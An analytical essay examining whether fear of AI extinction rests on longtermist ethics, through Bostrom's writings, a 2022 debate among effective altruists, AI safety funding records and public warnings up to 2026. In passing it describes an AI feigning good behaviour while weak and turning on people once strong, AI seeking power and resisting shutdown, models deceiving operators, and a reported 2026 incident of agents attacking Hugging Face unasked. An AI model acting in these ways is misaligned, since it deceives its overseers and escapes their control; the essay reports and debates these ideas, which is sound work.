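Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, argued for prioritizing existential risk reduction without assuming that humans would settle space. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, at least 10<sup>16</sup> people could live on it. Cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth at least 100 million lives. Counting only the seven billion people alive in 2013, the same cut would be worth 70 lives.

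Bostrom also wrote that perhaps the strongest reason to judge existential risk significant was "the extreme magnitude of the values at stake". This is close to what critics accuse longtermists of doing, since it puts the size of the possible loss ahead of any evidence that the loss is likely. The estimates he reported made this unnecessary. People who had studied the question typically put the total existential risk for the century at 10–20%, though he warned that these figures relied heavily on subjective judgement. If only half of such catastrophes killed everyone, a 10% risk would still mean 350 million expected deaths among people then alive. He lists AI as a danger alongside biotechnology and nanotechnology, but doesn't argue for including it.

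In a short section of the same paper, Bostrom gives other reasons for avoiding an existential catastrophe. One comes from the philosopher Robert Adams, who saw humanity's future as a shared project that includes science, art and our hopes for our grandchildren. A democratic reason is that most people alive today would probably favour preventing extinction if everyone deliberated about it, even if future people had no vote. Bostrom also argues that, since we already agree that a small genocide is wrong and a large one is no less wrong, killing everybody is presumably wrong too. He mentions the religious idea that God might object to our destroying His masterpiece. Ord's five grounds for protecting humanity, published seven years later, partly overlap with this list.

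The public website offered less variety. In the Future of Humanity Institute's *Frequently Asked Questions*, written at the Oxford institute that Bostrom directed, the answer to "Why should I be concerned with existential risk?" consists entirely of estimates of how many people could live in the future and what follows from them. One result values that cut in risk of a millionth of a percentage point at ten billion lives, a hundred times the correct figure of 100 million. When asked whether we should help people who exist now instead, *Frequently Asked Questions* answers that we should perhaps do both and that the philosophy is difficult, without mentioning that extinction would also kill them.

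The institute also wrote that a permanent failure to develop advanced technology would be an existential catastrophe, and that replacing ourselves with intelligent machines would not necessarily be one. Torres's hostile reading of the term "existential risk" is therefore close to what its inventors published. The term also fits the fear of being killed poorly. Bostrom defines "humanity" as intelligent life that originated on Earth, so if machines killed us and then flourished, that might not count as an existential catastrophe.

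### *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the argument about AI risk to a much wider audience. In the preface, he attributes our dominance over other animals to a modest advantage in general intelligence. The fate of gorillas depends more on us than on them, he writes, and ours could similarly come to depend on machines. He then argues that great intelligence can serve almost any final goal. He also argues that a highly intelligent AI would tend to seek power, which Thorstad disputes. Bostrom warns that an AI that understood its situation might behave well while it was weak and turn on us once it was strong.

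These are claims about minds and incentives, and they would be just as true or false if humanity had only one generation left.

Bostrom does discuss the far future in the book, estimating that the reachable universe could support at least 10<sup>58</sup> human lives, a million times his earlier figure. The universe's resources are part of his argument that AI is dangerous, because an AI with a use for a galaxy's worth of energy has a motive to seize it. The value of the lives supports only his moral conclusion on the last page, that reducing existential risk is our principal moral priority, "at least from an impersonal and secular perspective". That qualification allows readers with a different moral view to take the danger seriously but rank it lower.

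### The debate of 2022

By 2022, many effective altruists were introducing newcomers to AI risk by appealing to our duties to distant generations. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, thought this was a mistake. In *Post 45*, Nanda (2022) argued that most of what the movement does is justified if AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime and a biological disaster has at least a 0.1% chance. We expect bridges and planes to be far safer than that. His own estimate for AI was 10–20%.

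Nanda said he was highly sceptical of total utilitarianism and vaguely sympathetic to person-affecting views. He cared more about people alive now than about distant generations and did not "really identify as a longtermist". He thought these views had almost no practical consequences, and he still worked on AI safety. But he conceded that the moral arguments he set aside might matter much more to anyone who rejected his probability estimates.

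Two months later the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) made a similar case to a larger audience in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*. He cited Cotra's forecast of a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and 50% by 2052. He wrote that anyone under about fifty might therefore die because of such AI, along with everyone they know. He found it odd to begin instead by asking people whether they value their descendants in the year 30,000 as much as themselves.

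Alexander also doubted that the two approaches often lead to different choices, though he could construct a case in which they do. Suppose we can either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or remove a 1% chance of a war that kills ten billion, and poverty is a tenth as bad as death. Each option is then worth 100 million lives to someone who counts only the living, while a longtermist would choose to prevent the war. But such choices don't arise in practice. A one-in-a-million chance of preventing an apocalypse is worth about 7,000 lives, and saving that many through the best global health charities would cost $30 million. Alexander thought that anyone working on existential risk could achieve a much larger reduction with the same money.

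Several readers gave cases where he was wrong. One mentioned refuges, which have little value to someone who considers only people alive today. Another observed that longtermists want to permanently reduce existential risk to a low level, whereas someone concerned with present lives only needs it to stay low for a lifetime. A third thought the high risk estimates rested on brittle reasoning, and that a much lower estimate would change a longtermist's priorities less than anyone else's.

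MacAskill, who was about to publish *What We Owe the Future*, his book in defence of longtermism, wrote the longest reply to Alexander's post. He said he preferred to promote the weaker form of longtermism because he was more confident of it. He agreed that a sane world would do far more about global catastrophes even if everyone cared only about the next twenty years. But he disagreed about what to promote, because people recruited by an argument that works only in present circumstances may go wrong when circumstances change. He compared this to campaigning for people to eat less meat for their health, which may lead them to eat less beef but more chicken.

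MacAskill applied this to AI in a way that anticipated Bostrom's later models. People who don't care about future generations might hear how much AI could do for them, including a kind of digital immortality, decide that the risk is small by comparison, and become accelerationists. MacAskill said this view was already common in Silicon Valley.

He also doubted that appeals to fear were more persuasive. He reported that in message tests by Rethink Priorities, educated members of the public liked longtermism and existential risk about equally. AI came last of about ten dangers that governments might prepare for, though he didn't think this showed much. He said many people hated the idea of AI risk and saw it as a concern of "tech bros" or a doomsday cult. One reader replied that two of the three most successful messages in those tests were mainly about risk.

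### Whether the argument is longtermism repackaged

The debate gives critics grounds to suspect that longtermists began to talk about living people because the public disliked hearing about the distant future, while their own reasons stayed the same. If so, the argument from present lives is advertising, and we learn little about people's motives when they repeat it.

Some of what the participants wrote supports this suspicion. Alexander recommends his framing for conversations with non-philosophers and lists among its advantages that it forestalls attacks on longtermists for neglecting people who are suffering now. MacAskill discusses both ideas as "memes" to test on different audiences, though he limits this to ideas that he and his colleagues believe. One reader found the word "memes" off-putting, as if the aim were to trick people. In the comments on *Simplify EA pitches to holy shit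 x risk*, the forum version of Nanda's post, someone who appears to be Nanda writes that most people who write the movement's pitches and design its courses are longtermists, and that they choose whatever recruits best. The suspicion also fits the change from a decade earlier, when the institute's website offered the public only the argument from future lives.

Another reader of Alexander's post doubted that valuing future generations would leave someone's priorities unchanged, since it adds an enormous number of people to their moral concern. When two very different moral views recommend the same projects, one possible explanation is that someone chose the projects first and looked for the arguments afterwards.

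The dates count against the simplest version of the charge. Wiener feared for living people in 1960, before there was a longtermist movement. Bostrom worked out the interests of existing people in the same paper that introduced astronomical waste. Lewis published his person-affecting calculation in 2018. The researcher Andrew Critch wrote a long paper with David Krueger in 2020 about AI and "human existential safety". In the comments on Alexander's post, Critch explained that he had chosen that phrase because he didn't regard extinction as a distant problem that people could put off.

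Nanda's statement is good evidence for a different reason. He was writing mainly for effective altruists, many of whom were longtermists and some of whom controlled jobs and grants, so he had little to gain from telling them that he didn't share their view. And if the movement planned to hide its longtermism behind the fear of death, its best-known longtermist was publicly arguing against that plan. Most likely, some writers had always believed the argument from present lives and others took it up because it persuaded people.

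A change of emphasis doesn't show what people in the second group believe. A longtermist who tells a neighbour that AI might kill them both may mean it, because the longtermist's own life would be at risk too.

Published reasons are an uncertain guide to motives even when the author is candid. Nanda admitted that he found it hard to be motivated by a small chance of disaster, and that intellectual satisfaction and the company of people who admired the work motivated him more. Neither longtermism nor the fear of death would predict that. We would learn more by watching what people do when the two arguments call for different actions. MacAskill described one such test in his reply. If AI progress slowed and the danger receded for a decade, longtermists would look for the next-best way to help future generations, while people who had joined out of alarm would move on to other things. AI progress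 has not slowed since he wrote, so nobody has been able to run the test.

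## Funding records

Donors face a version of MacAskill's test whenever they choose between AI research and malaria nets, and many of them publish what they give and why. Their records are good evidence about historical dependence because they show who funded the field's growth. Critics also use the records as evidence about motives, which is harder to justify because a donor who fears for the eight billion people alive today might make the same donation as one who fears for trillions of future people.

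### Early donors

The investor Peter Thiel was the largest early backer of the Singularity Institute and gave it more than $1 million over several years. He has since turned against the people he funded, and in lectures in 2025 he gave Yudkowsky as an example of what a modern Antichrist might look like, because Yudkowsky wants to halt a technology. Thiel's gifts helped the institute survive, but they are weak evidence of what its staff believed or what Thiel believes now.

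Jaan Tallinn, whose remark about climate change Torres attacked, has been more consistent. He came across Yudkowsky's essays around 2009, became a large donor to the institute, and co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute.

In January 2015 Elon Musk pledged $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on keeping AI beneficial. He said he agreed with the leading AI researchers who thought such work important. Critics can fairly describe him as sympathetic to longtermism, because he called MacAskill's book on it "a close match for my philosophy", but he said this in 2022, seven years after the pledge.

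The Future of Life Institute's largest donation came from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. The creators of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, had sent him a huge quantity of it as publicity. In 2021 he gave much of it away, partly to Covid relief in India and partly to the institute, which valued its share at about $665 million. The institute now runs a fellowship in his name for doctoral and postdoctoral researchers who work on "existential safety". In a 2023 essay, Buterin wrote that AI worries him more than other technologies because it might leave no survivors, a reason that either a longtermist or the mother in the earlier example could give.

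### Open Philanthropy and its labels

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, did more than any other funders to build the field. They give through the foundation Good Ventures, which relies on recommendations from Open Philanthropy, a research organisation renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025.

Open Philanthropy did not use a longtermist label at first. In an early update on "global catastrophic risks", it ranked AI as a second priority, behind biosecurity and alongside geoengineering and geomagnetic storms. In 2016 its co-founder Holden Karnofsky announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that AI would become a major priority. He gave the three reasons Open Philanthropy gives for every cause: the problem is important, others neglect it, and funding can help make progress on it. By that October, Open Philanthropy had given about $7.5 million,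 including $5.5 million to start Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

Open Philanthropy adopted the longtermist label later, in 2021, when it divided its work between two chief executives, one for "Global Health and Wellbeing" and one for longtermism. It judged health grants roughly by the years of healthy life they added, and longtermist grants, which included AI, by something like how much they raised "the probability of a very long-lasting, positive future". Critics are therefore right that, while this arrangement lasted, the field's largest funder officially assessed its AI grants by their effect on the far future.

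In 2023 Open Philanthropy went back to the old name. It explained in its review of that year that AI and engineered pathogens "could threaten the lives of many people in the near future", so the risks weren't only long-term. In *AMA* (2023), a question-and-answer session about a hiring round, its staff said that nobody needs "a long-termist philosophical stance" to work on either risk, and that the renaming implied no particular change of strategy.

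A critic could see this as rebranding, since it came within about a year of the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had made longtermism notorious, and the same people kept making the same kind of grants. A defender could answer that the name was older than the label "longtermism", and that if the grants could continue under a different justification, they had never depended on the original one. Keeping the same strategy is consistent with both accounts. It would have been more informative if Open Philanthropy had started to judge AI grants by the same measure as malaria grants, but its review describes separate standards for the two sides of its grantmaking.

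Open Philanthropy says its health grants should buy a year of healthy life for about $50, so $1 billion should buy 20 million years. Lewis estimates that the 8 billion people now alive have an average of 32.5 years left, or about 260 billion years in total. By our calculation, $1 billion of AI grants would have to cut the chance that everyone dies by about one in 13,000 to do as much for living people. That is about 75 times the reduction Lewis assumed, but well below the one in a thousand assumed by the optimistic commenter on his post. So a donor with either moral view could approve the AI budget, depending on what they expect the research to achieve.

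Nobody has published a count of longtermists among the staff. At least one senior person, Alexander Berger, now chief executive, came to work on global public health and was at first "a bit skeptical" of the focus on AI, according to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. A 2023 hiring page from Open Philanthropy asked candidates for AI policy jobs to be comfortable with expected value and broadly sympathetic to the programme's premises, as set out in a short list of essays on AI. These criteria select for people who already find the danger plausible, but not directly for people who care about the far future.

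In October 2025 Coefficient Giving renamed its AI programme from "Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence" to "Navigating Transformative AI". Its *AI Program Update* (2025) says that people had mistaken the organisation for an opponent of technology, a reason unrelated to future generations. It also says that most of the organisation's AI money still goes towards preventing catastrophes.

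### The Future Fund and Jaan Tallinn's fund

Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund, which opened in February 2022, was openly longtermist. It aimed to improve humanity's long-term prospects, and MacAskill advised it. According to *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, a survey of grant databases, it gave about $32 million to AI safety between February and August. FTX went bankrupt in November, and many recipients had to return grants made in the previous three months.

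The collapse of FTX was a rough test of how far the field depended on one donor's money. Open Philanthropy, which says it never took money from FTX, helped some of the groups that had lost FTX funding and later planned to double its spending on catastrophic risks, if it could find good enough projects. Work on AI risk continued, but mostly because another funder from the same tradition stepped in. We don't know what would have happened if both funders had disappeared.

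Tallinn is the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gave about $53 million to AI safety from 2019 to roughly the end of 2023. The fund describes its purpose as the long-term survival and flourishing of sentient life, which is a longtermist aim. *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) lists the measures Tallinn wants, including certifying data centres, making companies liable for harm, limiting the speed of AI development and building off-switches. But someone who cared only about the next twenty years could want all of these too.

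Some of the same people also funded the AI companies. Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017, when it was still a non-profit, and Karnofsky joined its board. Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, Moskovitz took part, and FTX invested about $500 million the following year. This supports Salon's claim that people who feared AGI helped to start the race. The investments also gave the investors a financial interest, so their motives are harder to infer than if they had made gifts.

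### Recruits, fellowships and policy posts

For several years the field had more money than people. Open Philanthropy's *Longtermist EA movement building team* described longtermism as having a "funding overhang", in which important projects struggled to hire. Much of the money therefore went to recruitment. Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building* reports more than 1,270 grants worth over $440 million. The team responsible for them used to have "(Longtermism)" in its name.

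By the funders' account, the recruiting worked. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) says that one grantee, BlueDot Impact, has trained over 4,500 people in its courses. Another, MATS, pairs young researchers with mentors and reports that 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security. This is good evidence for the critics, because when a survey finds that AI safety researchers are worried, some of them are in the sample because a longtermist budget paid for their training. But a course can also change minds by giving good reasons, and the alumni's worry may be based entirely on what they learned about AI.

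Money also affects which questions people study. According to a guess in the Effective Altruism Forum post *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now*, groups that Open Philanthropy wouldn't fund, including most of those working on the mathematical theory of agents, could access only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money. The post also estimates that these groups had to meet a standard 1.5 to 3 times higher in one round of Tallinn's fund.

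The most controversial grants concern government. Open Philanthropy funds the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which has paid for fellows to work on technology policy in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* lists scholarships, career advice for people entering AI policy, and grants to research centres that brief governments. According to the 2023 hiring page, the governance programme had a target of over $100 million a year, and one new employee would direct $10–30 million towards American advocacy, possibly including lobbyists and media campaigns.

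Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, granted $100,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank that has worked with senior British officials for several years. The money pays for polling and a newsroom that has placed stories in *The Times*, the *Guardian* and elsewhere.

Critics say such grants bought influence, and the funders partly agree. Open Philanthropy claims in its review that policymakers would have acted more slowly without its efforts, and says its grantees contributed to Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit and that year's American executive order on AI. The Center for AI Safety, a grantee, organised the one-sentence warning of May 2023. In *AMA*, an employee speaking personally says that colleagues "spent a bunch of time" finding more people to sign it.

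Luke Muehlhauser, who has led the organisation's work on AI governance, writes in *lukeprog’s quick takes* that most concrete progress, including government AI institutes and export controls on chips, came from dozens of people working quietly for years. He adds that writings about AI risk had influenced many of them long before.

However, funders can't easily buy particular conclusions. Open Philanthropy points out that its grantees disagree. One grantee found that language models could help people with little training make pathogens, while another, RAND, reported that the models of the time didn't increase the risk. Similarly, a funder can pay someone to call professors and ask them to sign the statement, but a professor who thought it silly could decline.

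The donor's identity also limits the influence. Coefficient Giving told prospective donors in 2025 that policy groups do better with funders who match their politics, and that some useful conservative groups may not suit Good Ventures. It recommends finding more donors, partly so that its grantees don't depend on one source. This would reduce the concentration of funding, though a suspicious reader might say it also makes the concentration less visible.

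### How much of the money was longtermist

The two largest sums in 2015 and 2016 were Musk's $10 million and Open Philanthropy's $7.5 million. Effective altruists hadn't yet adopted the word "longtermism", so no funder called itself longtermist. It is more useful to count any funder that has ever used the label or stated a longtermist aim.

The table does this for three later years. The 2023 and 2024 rows use figures from *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, including its estimate that four companies' safety teams cost $32 million a year. The second 2024 row replaces that survey's $63.6 million for Open Philanthropy with the organisation's own total of $168 million, from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The 2026 row counts only grants from Coefficient Giving, Tallinn's fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and Longview Philanthropy,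 an adviser to rich donors that manages the fund formerly called the Longtermism Fund.

| Year and basis | Total | From longtermist funders | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, grants and company teams | $123 million | $81 million | 66% |
| 2024, grant databases and company teams | $143 million | $81 million | 56% |
| 2024, with Open Philanthropy's own total | $248 million | $185 million | 75% |
| 2026, grants only | About $1.6 billion | About $1.4 billion | 85% |

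These shares are rough, and the way people gather the data inflates them. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* deliberately focuses on effective altruist funds and leading AI companies. It cites an estimate that universities contribute about as much as effective altruists, even after heavily discounting loosely related research. Including this university funding would cut the 2023 share to about 40%.

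Counting government money also changes the longtermist share of funding. In April 2023 Britain announced £100 million, then about $125 million, for the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. It was unclear how many years the money had to last, but if all of it were counted in 2023, the longtermist share for that year would fall to a third. The US National Science Foundation offered $20 million for AI safety research over two years, but a quarter of that came from Open Philanthropy, a longtermist donor.

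Company spending is the largest gap in the 2026 row. The longtermist share would fall below half only if companies and governments together spent over $1.1 billion a year. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimates a company's contribution as twice its safety researchers' wages, to allow for computing and other costs. By that method, about 950 researchers earning $600,000 each would be enough. This seems possible for the industry in 2026, but companies don't publish the figures needed to check.

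The philanthropic records also have gaps. The survey counts only 38% of what Open Philanthropy says it committed in 2024, and Open Philanthropy's own total seems to exclude grants for AI policy. Longview mostly recommends gifts that other people make, so its total of $266 million since 2018 is little evidence of why individual donors gave. The Long-Term Future Fund has published no account of its grants since early 2024. American charities must file tax returns, but the public copies usually leave out donors' names.

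Even the total for 2024 is uncertain. Coefficient Giving estimates that philanthropies spent $9–15 billion on climate change in 2023, about twenty times what they spent on AI safety in 2024. That implies $450–750 million for AI safety, at least four times the $111 million in the grant databases. Coefficient Giving's own $168 million would then be 22–37% of the total, instead of the large majority.

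The records clearly show that funding is growing. Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to AI safety, security and training in 2025 and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August alone. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to a new research organisation called Resolution. Coefficient Giving says it is moving quickly because transformative AI may arrive within a few years.

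New donors have been slower to appear. *AI safety funder bulletin* finds that the OpenAI Foundation is the only big funder new to the field. The foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, plans to give away $1 billion across all its causes in 2026. Its AI programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and the effects of AI on young people. None of these needs a longtermist justification, but the foundation's wealth depends on the success of an AI company, so critics who wanted less longtermist money in AI safety may not prefer this source.

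### From money to motive

Donors are a biased sample of the people concerned about AI extinction risk, because self-interest gives people little reason to fund research. Someone who spent $1 billion purely to cut their own risk of death by one in 13,000 would be valuing their life at $13 trillion. Large donors to AI safety must therefore care about other people, and longtermists care about more of them than anyone else does. We would expect longtermists to dominate the donor lists even if they were a small minority of the people concerned.

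Moskovitz and Tuna's other gifts are better evidence about their ethics. Open Philanthropy, which they fund, had given $2.8 billion in total up to about 2023. Grant databases record $336 million of that, or 12%, as going to AI safety. Open Philanthropy's two largest grants were for malaria and vitamin A programmes. A strong longtermist who believed AI was the greatest threat to the far future would be unlikely to divide the money this way. Moskovitz and Tuna have spread it across causes favoured by several moral outlooks, including longtermism.

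AI's share has since risen to about a third of the roughly $1 billion that Coefficient Giving directed in 2025. During the same period the organisation dropped the longtermist label and came to expect powerful AI sooner. Its AI grants grew fastest after it dropped the label, which would be odd if longtermism had been the main influence on the budget. The change in forecast explains the increase much better, although the collapse of FTX also left good projects without a funder.

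Even so, without longtermist donors, the field would probably have been smaller and less vocal in 2023, and some of the people who now advise governments would have had other careers. A critic can reasonably conclude that the amount of concern, and the number of experts who voice it, partly reflect the donors' philosophy. But an argument doesn't depend on longtermism just because a longtermist donor funded it. If a researcher shows that a model can deceive its operators, others can repeat the experiment regardless of who funded it.

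### Money against regulation

The same reasoning applies to people who think the danger is exaggerated. In August 2025 investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of political committees, with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. It says it opposes a patchwork of state laws that would slow American innovation and help China. Its initial commitments were several times the $10–30 million that Open Philanthropy had offered its new employee for a first year of advocacy.

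These backers stand to lose money if strict rules pass, so they have a more direct interest in the outcome than Moskovitz and Tuna do. That is a good reason not to take their word that AI is safe, but it isn't a reason to think AI is dangerous, and state laws might be as clumsy as Leading the Future claims. Anyone who dismisses the fear of extinction because longtermists funded it would also have to dismiss the case against regulation because investors funded it.

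Some researchers disagree with their funders. Thorstad worked on his criticisms of longtermism and of the case for AI risk as a research fellow at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which Open Philanthropy helped to fund. Readers who find his objections convincing have no reason to reject them because of this funding.

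## Public warnings since 2023 and the reasons they give

A much wider range of people have signed public warnings since 2023 than the donor lists suggest, including Nobel laureates, evangelical leaders, AI executives and Prince Harry. We can compare the reasons they give with those that critics attribute to people who fear extinction.

### Three joint statements

The Center for AI Safety released its one-sentence statement on extinction in May 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* followed in October 2025. Its signatories want governments to prohibit superintelligence until certain conditions hold. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, in which they asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research.

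| | May 2023 | October 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Hundreds of experts and executives, including Hinton, Bengio, Altman and Amodei | Over 71,000 people, including Hinton, Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and Prince Harry | About 1,200 employees, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI |
| Request | Make the risk a global priority | Prohibit superintelligence until it is safe and the public agrees | Develop the means to slow down |
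| Extinction | The main subject | Last in a list of concerns | Not mentioned |
| Future generations | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The 2023 statement puts AI "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war. Neither of those is likely to kill everyone, so a strong longtermist who thought AI might do so would want to rank it far above them. Someone who judges risks by the number of deaths could accept the comparison. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Hendrycks, the centre's director, said that the public wasn't thinking about pandemics before COVID-19, and argued that governments should set up institutions now so that AI doesn't catch them off guard. The signatories included a former president of Estonia and professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology, but not Meta's leaders.

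The 2025 statement fits longtermism even less well. Its signatories want the ban to last until there is "strong public buy-in" as well as broad scientific agreement that superintelligence will be safe. Only people alive at the time can give that buy-in. If they never gave it, humanity would never build superintelligence, which Bostrom's former institute would have classed as an existential catastrophe. Requiring public buy-in is much closer to Häggström's demand for consent than to anything in the astronomical waste argument.

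But signing the 2025 statement doesn't show that a person fears extinction. The institute's introduction lists economic obsolescence and the loss of freedom, dignity and control before "even potential human extinction". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes several signatories on their reasons. One of them, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, objected mainly to AI that imitates people, grooms children and makes money from advertisements.

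The employees who signed in July 2026 also had varied reasons. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". Christian Ryan of Anthropic called an American-backed effort "existential" for the liberties of the free world and the prosperity of everyone, a reason unrelated to extinction. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because a plan would be better than a panicked response to a crisis.

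One OpenAI employee, who posts as viemccoy, looks forward to a galaxy shared with many artificial superintelligences and assured accelerationist followers that the pause would not last forever. Nanda, who now works at Google DeepMind and wrote in 2022 that he didn't really identify as a longtermist, signed the same text, and the signatures alone don't show how their moral views differ.

### What the drafters left out

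In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger thezvi praises the drafters of the July 2026 statement for not spelling out the full existential threat, which allowed people to sign without endorsing a particular view of the danger. Soares, whom he quotes, instead accuses the drafters of "softpedaling". Soares says experts disagree about whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%. If engineers disagreed in this way about a bridge, he says, it would look bad for them to begin a joint statement by promising better commutes.

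This makes the last row of the table weak evidence about motives. If the drafters left out extinction, which many signatories fear, they could also have left out future generations, which probably fewer would mention. We can learn less about any one signatory's views from a statement that has to satisfy many people.

Private remarks are more informative than public ones, though we usually have them second-hand. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) raised the possibility that the 2023 statement was a marketing ploy. When Coxon resigned in 2026, he denied that the fear is a stunt. He said that executives choose their words in the press "to sound sensible", but that he had heard the same people express fear privately.

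If Coxon is right, the executives were hiding how frightened they were, not a concern for the distant future. But he is only one witness, and he resigned in protest. He also complained that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed "the civilizational stakes", so his own concern may extend beyond people alive today.

### Hinton, Bengio and Russell

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate". He added that nobody knows how to estimate it. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports that he mentioned AI designing viruses, launching cyberattacks and causing chaos just by talking to people. Because his forecast covers the next ten years, it is alarming even without longtermist ethics.

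Bengio told Canadian MPs in March that companies shouldn't deploy models that people could use against us or that could escape human control. In a TED talk, he said that researchers had expected such AI to take decades or centuries, but that it might now take only a few years. He has also said that we had decades to respond to climate change but may not have that long with AI.

Bengio's emphasis on timing suggests that he has living people in mind, and that he took from Bostrom a view about machines rather than one about the far future. The date of extinction matters much more to someone concerned with living people than to a longtermist, although a longtermist would also have reason to speak up as the danger came closer.

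Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, defended the 2025 statement as a request for adequate safety measures. He said the developers themselves think their technology has a significant chance of causing human extinction, and he asked whether such measures were too much to ask. People could make the same argument about a nuclear reactor without considering future generations.

### Yudkowsky and Soares

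Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that there is no reason AI would stop improving at the human level. Engineers grow neural networks through training instead of designing them piece by piece, so they can't inspect a system's plans. The goals engineers try to train into a system may not last once it can rewrite itself. A capable system might then treat people as obstacles because they could shut it down or limit its resources.

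In an interview for Exame's *Superinteligência fora de controle pode ser mais perigosa que arma nuclear* (2026), Soares says his book's title isn't a claim of certainty. He compares it to warning that everyone will die if the bus goes over the cliff. A tree might catch the bus, he says, but it makes sense to stop the bus before discussing the exact odds. He also says AIs might keep some people in a kind of zoo, or breed them as we bred dogs, but he thinks this is unlikely and doesn't see it as a reason to drop his demand for an international ban.

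Everyone on the bus is already alive, and the argument would work just as well if none of them wanted children. Readers may still suspect that Yudkowsky and Soares chose this argument because it sells books, especially as Yudkowsky has written at length about what would make the long-term future worth having. Soares's *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* makes an equally blunt prediction that "everyone on Earth will die" if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with anything like current techniques.

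His personal finances suggest that he means it. Soares has paid nothing into his American retirement account for about ten years, according to IBTimes UK's *Former Google Engineer Believes AI Could Wipe Out Humanity Within 10 Years*, and puts the chance of extinction in less than a decade above 50%. This is the impatience that economists would expect from someone who thinks he may not live to be old. It is good evidence that he believes his forecast, but it doesn't tell us whether he would mind his own death, everyone else's or the loss of the future most. (Musk has suggested that retirement savings may matter less for the opposite reason, because AI could make everyone rich.)

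### Amodei's case for a slower pace

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has tried to distance himself from people like Yudkowsky. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) criticised "doomerism", by which he meant both the belief that doom is inevitable and quasi-religious thinking about AI risks. Eight months later he called for the industry to slow down.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for changing his mind, neither of which concerns future generations. The first is that AI has begun to speed up the development of its successors, which could outrun our ability to understand and control them. The second is that in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei worries that within 6–12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds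 of billions of dollars in damage.

He also explains the harm a delay could do. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5–10 years. He therefore faces the trade-off in Bostrom's models between the people AI might kill and the people it might save. He favors a modest delay because he believes an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

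Even if AI would have prevented every death in the meantime, a one-year delay would be worthwhile for people alive today if it cut the chance of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points, and a two-year delay if it cut it by about 1.6. If the chance of extinction is 10%, Hinton's figure, reducing it by a sixth would be enough to justify a two-year delay.

Amodei rejected the idea of a pause in 2023 because researchers could have done little with the time. Models were too weak to deceive anyone or act effectively in the world, so studying them would have been like researching human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Bostrom similarly advises waiting until the systems worth studying exist. Amodei's position would also suit a company already ahead, since he wants rivals to slow down together and says the leading developers could do so without losing their commercial advantage. The Indian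 Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

### Politicians and religious leaders

Politicians who warn about AI usually cite scientists to establish the danger and appeal to familiar values to justify a response. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that the left-wing US senator Bernie Sanders cited Hinton and other scientists who fear that AI could become independent of human control. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, called for a ban on superintelligence after Meta's AI chief warned that people might lose control of self-improving systems.

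On the right, Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck signed the 2025 statement, but their signatures don't show which of its concerns they share. Vice President J. D. Vance told AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop". That sounds like a warning about losing control, but it is too short to reveal much about his reasons. Mark Beall, another signatory, was clearer when he said that prudence demands we listen when AI researchers warn of extinction, and described superintelligence without safeguards as "power without moral restraint".

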